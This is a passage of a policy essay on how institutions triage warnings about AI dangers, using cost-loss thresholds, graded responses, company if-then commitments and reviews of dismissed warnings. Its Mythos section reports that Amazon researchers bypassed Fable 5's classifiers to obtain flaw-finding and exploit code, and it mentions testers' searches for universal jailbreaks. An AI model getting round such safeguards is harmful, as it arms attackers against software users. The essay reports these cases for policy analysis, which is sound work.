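If C is 1, e is 50% and L is 100, the threshold is 2%. Suppose an institution takes this step for 50 unrelated alarms, each 2% likely to be right. It spends 50 in total. On average, 49 alarms come to nothing and the step prevents 50 in damage from the one real danger, so the institution breaks even. If each alarm were 3% likely to be right, the institution would prevent more damage than it spent, although 97% of the alarms would still come to nothing.

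Most institutions choose among several steps, so they should apply the rule to what each step adds to the ones before it. The figures in the table are invented and assume a loss of 100.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss prevented | Worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.01 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Prepare | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Restrict | 3 | 20% | 15% |
| Halt | 15 | 30% | 50% |

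Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. If a ministry thinks one intelligence explosion in five would end in disaster, the chance of disaster before 2029 is a little over 10% on Kokotajlo's figure and about 4% on Erdil's. Both are high enough to justify monitoring and preparing but too low to justify a restriction, so the ministry can begin preparing before the two forecasters agree.

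Officials tend to argue about p and neglect e, which depends heavily on timing. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that companies can patch software within weeks of learning about a flaw, but vaccines, resilient infrastructure and equipment stockpiles take much longer. By the time a government has strong evidence of a biological danger, e may have fallen almost to zero, so it has to start preparing on weaker evidence than it would need for a hacking danger of the same size.

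### Where the rule breaks down

If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the rule justifies any useful precaution, however burdensome. People who warn of extinction are often tempted to argue this way. Raising L in the table from 100 to 1,000 also lowers the thresholds a great deal, so that restriction is worth adding above 1.5% and a halt above 5%. Kokotajlo's figure would then justify a halt and Erdil's would not, so their disagreement about the odds would matter after all.

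Treating the loss as infinite also makes it impossible to weigh the harm a precaution might do. Halting one careful company could help a careless one take the lead, and if that raised the chance of extinction even slightly, the expected loss from halting would be infinite too. When every option concerns the same catastrophe, officials can leave out the size of the loss, L, and ask which step lowers the probability most for the money, after subtracting any increase the step itself causes.

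The probabilities may also be little better than invention. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that with advanced AI the difficulty starts before anyone estimates a probability, because nobody can list all the harms that might need one. Their model comes from terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the south-west. They propose that one group write scenarios of AI catastrophes in similar detail and a separate group of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Keeping the groups apart is sensible, since people who have written a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is. But the underwriters would have almost no past cases to learn from, whereas fire insurers have thousands.

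The rule reduces this problem because an official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If credible estimates of a danger run from 1% to 20%, all of them justify monitoring and none justifies a halt. Whether to prepare or restrict depends on which estimate is right, so better evidence is worth gathering for those decisions.

Irreversible steps need a higher threshold because an institution that takes one can't wait to learn more first. In the first example, suppose a reliable sign would appear before the harm, and a precaution taken then would still prevent 40% of the loss instead of 50%. Acting at once gains 50p − 1 on average. Waiting gains 39p, because the institution then takes the precaution only if the danger is real. Acting at once is therefore better only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 2% if no sign will come.

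Inaction can also be irreversible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a government cannot recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), or advanced chips once they have left the country. In such cases the cautious course is to delay the release or sale, because the government can still allow it later.

A limited budget raises the threshold further. Suppose a ministry has received 30 alarms, and a precaution against each would cost 1 and prevent half of a loss of 100. Ten of the dangers are 12% likely, ten are 6% likely and ten are 3% likely. All 30 precautions pass the 2% test, but a ministry with a budget of 10 can afford only the first ten. It should rank precautions by peL/C, the expected loss each prevents per unit spent, and show the finance ministry which ones it could not fund. Each precaution against a 6% danger, for example,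 would have prevented an expected loss of three times its cost. The ministry should also look for precautions that help against several dangers at once, such as hiring people who can test a model.

### A ladder of responses

The simplest way to apply this is a graded response, a series of increasingly demanding steps, each tied to a level of evidence. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Rung | Evidence needed | Expires after | Way back down |
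|---|---|---|---|
| Log: record the warning | Somebody has given it | Never | None needed |
| Monitor: watch chosen indicators | A mechanism that competent people can't rule out | 1 year | The indicators stay absent when they should have appeared |
| Investigate: test the claim | An indicator appears, or a witness had direct access | 60 days | Independent testers can't reproduce the finding |
| Prepare: train staff, buy supplies, draft orders | Credence above the cost-loss threshold | 1 year | Stop buying, keep what exists |
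| Restrict: limit who can use a system, or for what | Outsiders have confirmed a dangerous capability | 90 days | Safeguards pass an agreed test |
| Halt: stop use or development | Serious harm is under way or close, and a restriction would not stop it | 14 days | The developer meets a published condition |

An institution should investigate a warning if the findings could change its estimate of the odds enough to call for a different level of response. If no plausible finding would do that, its experts' time is better spent on another warning.

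Preparation should be a separate stage of the response because it saves time later without committing anyone to the more drastic step. In the swine flu case, officials could have made the vaccine and decided separately whether to inject it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The participants disagreed on much, including whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, but they ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if the AI danger proved false.

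Officials need not escalate one step at a time. If agents are already attacking hospitals, a government should order a halt immediately and investigate while it is in force.

Expiry dates can fail if an institution renews a restriction out of habit, or if it stands down because nothing happened, as the Israeli army did in September 2023. It helps to vary who bears the burden of proof with the level of response. Anyone who wants to stop monitoring or preparation should have to make the case, because these take few resources. Restrictions and halts are disruptive, so they should lapse unless someone shows why the danger remains.

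### If-then commitments

A company can also promise in advance what it will do at each level. In an if-then commitment, it names a condition, such as a model being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the action it will take if that condition is met. Sceptics and alarmists can support the same commitment, because sceptics expect the company will never have to carry it out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known example. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

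Part of the plan worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and the idea influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor reported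 that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In place of the pause, the company now sets public goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and has outsiders review it in certain circumstances.

Ambiguous thresholds are a real problem, and other institutions should learn from it. The argument about competitors is a much weaker defence, because a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and a strong competitor is the most obvious one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The last view goes too far, since the filters exist. But a regulator should not count on a safeguard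 that a company can withdraw just before it is due. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. Some of the changes may have been small, but an official who relies on the policy has to keep checking which version is in force.

An if-then commitment is harder to escape if someone else can enforce it. A legislature can put it into law, or a government can write it into a contract. Even a voluntary promise is stronger if an outside evaluator decides whether the condition has been met, and if changes to the promise require several months' notice and never apply to a model already in training.

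Competition is harder to address because several companies must make the promise together. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how companies might coordinate among themselves. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They then study the capability, add precautions, and resume only when they meet set conditions. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US antitrust law might prevent such an agreement, so a government that wants one may have to permit it explicitly.

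In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would, on its own, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. He wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). In the same essay he rejected a general pause but wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This is also an if-then commitment, but it has no threshold, and Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

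### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On the ladder, this was a restriction. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, but it set no expiry date for the restriction.

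At first outsiders could check very little. A sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that nobody else could evaluate the model. The UK AI Security Institute did test it, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up over earlier models, especially in attacks with many steps. But, as Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

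In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two claims behind the alarm. One was that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI pooled about 15 benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

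The evidence was mixed on the other claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not "just hype", but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

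If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimates, ordinary progress would bring other models to its level in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 on the wider interval. After that, keeping the model from the public would prevent little, because attackers could use those models instead. The restriction gave defenders a few months, which is worthwhile for software that they can patch in weeks.

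On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and sent them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and found none, though the UK institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic had replaced a restriction on the whole model with a restriction on a small share of its uses, which inconvenienced most customers much less. Biologists were affected more, because most of their questions, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model.

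Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

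The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

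If other available models can do the same thing, removing one of them prevents almost none of the loss. Suppose e is 1%, C is 1 and L is 100. The threshold is 100%, so no probability would justify the halt. This reasoning relies on Anthropic's account of the finding, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the order. The government may have known something that Anthropic did not.

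The officials also had some reason to act fast. Amazon was a credible source, and on 12 June nobody in government could be sure that the bypass was narrow. They could easily have defended a halt of a day or two while somebody tried the same requests on other models. Their mistake was to impose a halt without publishing a condition for ending it. The government's terms for lifting the controls did not include one either. AEI quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. None of these promises shows whether the danger that prompted the order had passed.

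The halt did harm beyond the lost sales. Allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate as saying that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the next company to discover a dangerous ability in its own model will hesitate to tell the government. To prevent this, officials could promise to investigate voluntary reports first and order a halt only if harm is close.

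Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on the first. These are good questions for the "investigate" rung, but the companies should not be the only ones to decide which scores require action.

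### Precaution, resilience and waiting

The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), published in February by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

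The dilemma is less severe because governments have options between sweeping regulation and doing nothing. They can begin with cheap steps long before the data are conclusive, and expiry dates make useless measures less likely to become permanent. The dilemma remains for a few important decisions that cannot be made gradually, such as whether to let a developer publish a model's weights.

Several writers connected with the research organisation RAND think governments should do more in advance. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that presidents have repeatedly had to improvise when foreseeable trends turned into crises. They want national security leaders to plan for disruptive AI whether they are bullish or bearish about it. The title is stronger than the argument, since leaders can plan for the worst without believing it is likely. Chorev and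 Predd also want to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which could speed up the AI race.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) avoids that problem by proposing to make the United States better able to withstand whatever happens, and so less tempted to rush, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives an economic reason for the same policy. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex, tightly connected systems. A country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could then end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

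This is the most persuasive case for early action, because backups, trained responders and secure software are useful against many dangers and do not depend on anyone's forecast. But Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents much smaller than a national or global catastrophe. Backups might prevent little of the loss from a superintelligence that nobody can control, so someone who gives that danger a substantial probability will want restrictions as well.

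The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that early limits on access concentrate control of AI in a few companies and draw money away from making systems more secure. The first point fairly describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose who got the best tool for defending software. The second fits less well, since the programme paid for a great deal of defensive work. A government could address the first point by having a public body decide who gets access and reserving places for small companies and volunteer maintainers.

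Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the investor Marc Andreessen and Trump's former chief AI adviser, David Sacks, dismiss most warnings about advanced AI as the hypotheticals of "doomers". Sacks did concede that the hacking risk from Mythos was "more on the real side". Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* accepts that the White House had underrated advanced AI but argues that overreaction could do much more damage. The halt in June supports that worry, as well as Leicht and Phillips-Robins's argument that governments overreact when they have prepared no milder option. Within weeks of the Mythos warning, some officials proposed requiring companies to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do.

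The argument that restraint speeds up the race, or hands it to China, is strongest against a halt by one country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China races on, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would rather adjust the speed of development than stop it, but admits that nobody has worked out how.

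Under the rule, Lifland and Amodei disagree about e as well as p. A pause that China ignored would prevent little, but one that led to a treaty might prevent a great deal. Evidence about whether China would negotiate could therefore affect the decision to pause more than another forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and a government can start looking for that evidence without pausing anything.

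## Checking whether the triage works

If a ministry throws away ten unrelated warnings unread, and each is 5% likely to be right, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are wrong. Its record would then look the same as that of a ministry that studied all ten and sensibly decided not to act. A few years without a disaster therefore show very little about how good an institution's triage is. A single disaster doesn't show much either, because it can happen even when officials weighed the evidence well. To tell good triage from luck, reviewers have to look at how officials reached their decisions, including decisions nobody has complained about.

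### What studies of failure leave out

Institutions usually review their handling of warnings after something has gone wrong, and scholars have mostly done the same. The political scientist Steve Chan objected in a 1979 article, *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, that researchers who start from a famous surprise can nearly always find signs that came before it, but leave out the occasions when the same signs led to nothing. Clarke and Eddy's checklist also leaves out those occasions.

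Suppose a ministry has dismissed 200 warnings and three of them turn out to be right. An inquiry finds that all three came from someone with direct access to the evidence, and recommends acting on every such warning. If 60 of the other 197 also came from someone with direct access, the new rule would have meant 63 responses, of which three were needed. The rule could still be worthwhile if the responses took little effort and the harm was great, but the inquiry can't judge that without reading the other 197 files.

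Chan also argued that people should judge warnings by their use in policy as well as their accuracy. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's school for analysts, likewise ranks limiting damage above predicting correctly, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 show why. By Davis's account, intelligence agencies had said clearly for months that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and many officials believed them. That warning was a success if judged on accuracy alone, but the government still did not take protective measures on the scale required.

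### Grades in place of success and failure

In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) quotes Chan's advice not to "hasten to label" past episodes as successes or failures. Ikani instead proposes five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure. Reviewers give separate grades for analysis (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached people who could act) and politics (whether those people considered it on its merits). Ikani graded three cases.

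| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 election, United States | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, European Union | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case shows how a single verdict would hide which step failed. Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network, and in 2015 it told the Americans that the group was inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. That September an FBI agent rang the committee's switchboard and asked for its cybersecurity team. The committee had none, so the operator transferred the agent to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 of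 its emails. Someone who recorded only "warning failure" might have ordered more spying, although the analysts had been right a year earlier.

Faster communication would not have helped the European Union. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues about Russia in person, but many of those colleagues dismissed them as hawks.

Separate grades also let an institution start its review before it knows whether a warning was right. Dario Amodei's warning reached Trump within days, but Trump dismissed it as a hoax, so it did well on process and badly on politics. The institution can't grade the analysis until the period covered by the warning is over.

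Ikani's scheme can give officials a good political grade for dismissing a warning if they did so on substance. This is essential for triage because most warnings will rightly get little response. But all three of Ikani's cases involve warnings that came true, so Chan's main objection to such schemes is still unanswered. An institution should also apply the scheme to false alarms and quiet dismissals, and give analysts credit for correctly judging that a danger was unlikely.

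### Who should have been surprised

*An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) separates being surprised from being at fault. Based on six crises and more than 170 interviews, it has reviewers establish who was surprised, by what and how badly before blaming anyone. A surprise is partial if people thought the event possible but unlikely, significant if they thought it very unlikely or impossible, and perfect if they had never considered it.

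METR's November report on Anthropic fits this scale well. The mechanism did not surprise the *AI 2027* forecasters at all, but the timing was a significant surprise because they had thought so much progress by November very unlikely. A ministry that had never considered the mechanism would have had a perfect surprise and much more to correct.

Soon after an event, reviewers should ask analysts and decision-makers how much it surprised them, because people misremember. Analysts may recall being less surprised than they were, since surprise suggests they did their job badly, and decision-makers may recall being more surprised, since that excuses them for not acting. Reviewers can avoid relying on memory if both groups write down beforehand how likely they think the event is.

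After establishing who was surprised, reviewers can put six questions to the file.

| Whom it concerns | Criterion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Accuracy | Were they right on the points that mattered? |
| Analysts | Timeliness | Did they report while there was still something to do? |
| Analysts | Convincingness | Were they clear, specific and honest about their confidence? |
| Decision-makers | Attention | Did they give a well-supported warning enough time? |
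| Decision-makers | Openness | Did they listen to claims they disliked? |
| Decision-makers | Acceptance | If they rejected sound analysis, did they have a good reason? |

Ikani and colleagues make allowances for how hard the case was to diagnose, the institution's staff and expertise, and the political conditions at the time, such as a change of government or a competing crisis. They also allow ministers to accept an analysis without acting on it, or to doubt a source with a known bias. They do not accept laziness, denial or wishful thinking as reasons for disbelief.

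A lack of expertise should excuse mistakes only for a limited time. A ministry with nobody who can interpret an AI test result deserves some sympathy the first time this leads to a mistake. If it still hasn't hired such a person a year later, the lack of expertise is itself a failure of triage.

Triage can reach a correct decision through a flawed process. One analyst may overstate how capable a model is while another understates how easily someone could misuse it, and the two errors can cancel out. Reviewers should therefore read the reasoning behind correct decisions as critically as the reasoning behind wrong ones.

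### A yearly review of the files

The review works only if the office keeps the warnings it dismisses. Each file should contain the record made when the warning arrived, the officials' reasons, and the name of whoever made the decision. Once a year, someone who took no part in the decisions should read a random sample of the files, with the decisions and everything that happened later removed. If this reader would have investigated many of the warnings that the office dismissed, the office should find out why its judgment differed from the reader's.

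A small sample can give false reassurance. Suppose an office has dismissed 400 warnings, 27 of which deserved investigation. A random sample of 40 would miss all 27 about one time in 20. Finding no wrongly dismissed warnings in the sample is good evidence that the office isn't dismissing sound warnings in large numbers, but it can't show that the office has missed none.

The office should also give its own probabilities a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose two offices assess the same 25 claims that AI will gain some ability within a year, and six come true. One office gives 80% to five of the claims, four of which come true, and 10% to the other twenty, two of which come true. Its score is

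(4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 25 = 0.104

The other office gives every claim 24% and scores 0.182, which is worse. Both offices are perfectly calibrated, meaning events happened as often as the offices' probabilities implied. But only one has sorted the claims, which is the purpose of triage. An office should therefore compare its score with the score it would have got by giving every claim the base rate.

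Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so most of the scored questions should be about earlier steps that could lead to one, such as whether a model will break into a particular test network by June. Officials should avoid scoring questions whose answers depend on their own precautions, as the outcome of the Y2K warnings did.

Each file also needs to record the action the warning led to, such as a test, a purchase, an order or a meeting that reached a decision. "Noted" is not an acceptable entry, but "No action, because the model cannot yet do this" is, because someone can check that reason later. Without that option, staff would invent a small action for every file. Setting targets for the number of warnings would be just as harmful. Davis reports that one senior policymaker was indignant at agencies that seemed to issue warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

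Finally, every dismissed file should name the indicator that would reopen it and the person who watches for it. When Israeli officers judged the Jericho Walls plan to be beyond Hamas's abilities, nobody told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting it into practice, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). A line in the file naming those signs would have connected the lookouts' reports of training to the plan. For an AI warning dismissed because no model could carry out the attack, the indicator might be how models perform on the UK AI Security Institute's next cyber range.

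### Who should do the work

An institution can give this work to dedicated staff, all its analysts or an official dissenter. Governments have tried all three, and the results don't clearly favour any of them.

The US Watch Committee, with its full-time staff, is the longest trial of a dedicated body. China intervened in Korea within months of the committee's creation, and Grabo counts both that and the Tet Offensive among the classic cases in which either the warning or the response was inadequate. But a list of famous surprises is the kind of evidence Chan distrusted, and other agencies kept issuing their own warnings, so nobody can say how much worse things would have been without the committee. In 1975 the government abolished the committee and cut its research staff heavily.

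A single official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, took over the coordinating role in 1979 but had little support. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a task force called the agencies' warning capability "sparse and unfocused" and recommended making the officer plainly accountable for it. Hanauer and Connell report that this did not fully happen until 2006. The task force also concluded that every major warning failure in five decades had happened because the agencies failed to put scattered pieces of information together, not because they simply lacked information. This is a good argument for making it somebody's job to combine them.

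By most accounts the specialist warning post disappeared in 2011. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, explained that "every officer is a warning officer". This had long been CIA doctrine alongside the specialist post, but Davis doubted that it described what analysts achieved, as opposed to what they intended. When the agencies cut staff in the 1990s, long-range warning suffered more than reporting on current events, and after September 2001 managers moved more people to immediate threats. Robert Hutchings and Gregory Treverton, who both chaired the National Intelligence Council, add that nobody is accountable for a task assigned to everyone.

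Kimmelman (2017), in *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*, found that no one in the US agencies then had the job of assessing evidence from all of them together. There is now a senior adviser for warning, with few staff. Yet the most impressive recent American warning, of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, came about a decade after the specialist warning post had gone. A source close to the decision to invade probably mattered more than how the agencies were organised.

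After the 1973 war, the Israeli army followed the Agranat Commission's advice and set up a devil's advocate unit to challenge the prevailing assessment. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head challenged the prevailing view in two papers, on 21 and 26 September 2023, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. The papers went to decision-makers in the army and the government, and the officer made the same case at two meetings that week. Senior officials ignored both papers, as The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports, and by then the unit had shrunk to a handful of people.

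This account comes from a letter the officer wrote after the attack, but the papers had gone to many people who could have contradicted it. A fair judgement of the unit would also count the times it challenged the consensus and was wrong. Colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree, because they expect disagreement whether or not there is a danger. An institution can reduce this problem by scoring the dissenters' probabilities like everyone else's, and by requiring a named official to answer each paper in writing and say what evidence would change their mind.

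Davis recommends that ordinary units do most of the warning work, because they have the expertise and the contacts, and that a small specialist office issue independent warnings and temporarily take in analysts whose conclusions embarrass their colleagues. No trial has shown that this mixture works better, but it suits AI warnings well. The people who understand a model's test results will usually work in technical teams, and two or three others can keep the files, run the yearly review and make sure somebody answers the dissenters.

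### Signs that the process is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever reopens a dismissed warning | The files name no indicators, or nobody watches them | A random sample of dismissals |
| Every alarm gets the same middling response | Officials want to protect themselves from blame | Whether stronger responses go with higher odds and greater harm |
| Reviews happen only after disasters | Nobody has fixed a date for them | False alarms and dismissals from the same year |
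| Most files end with "noted" | No named person has to decide | Who signed the last ten |
| Probabilities stay the same from year to year | Staff copy the old figure | Whether any indicator moved in that time |
| The devil's advocate never gets a reply | The institution keeps the unit for show | When someone last changed a decision because of it |
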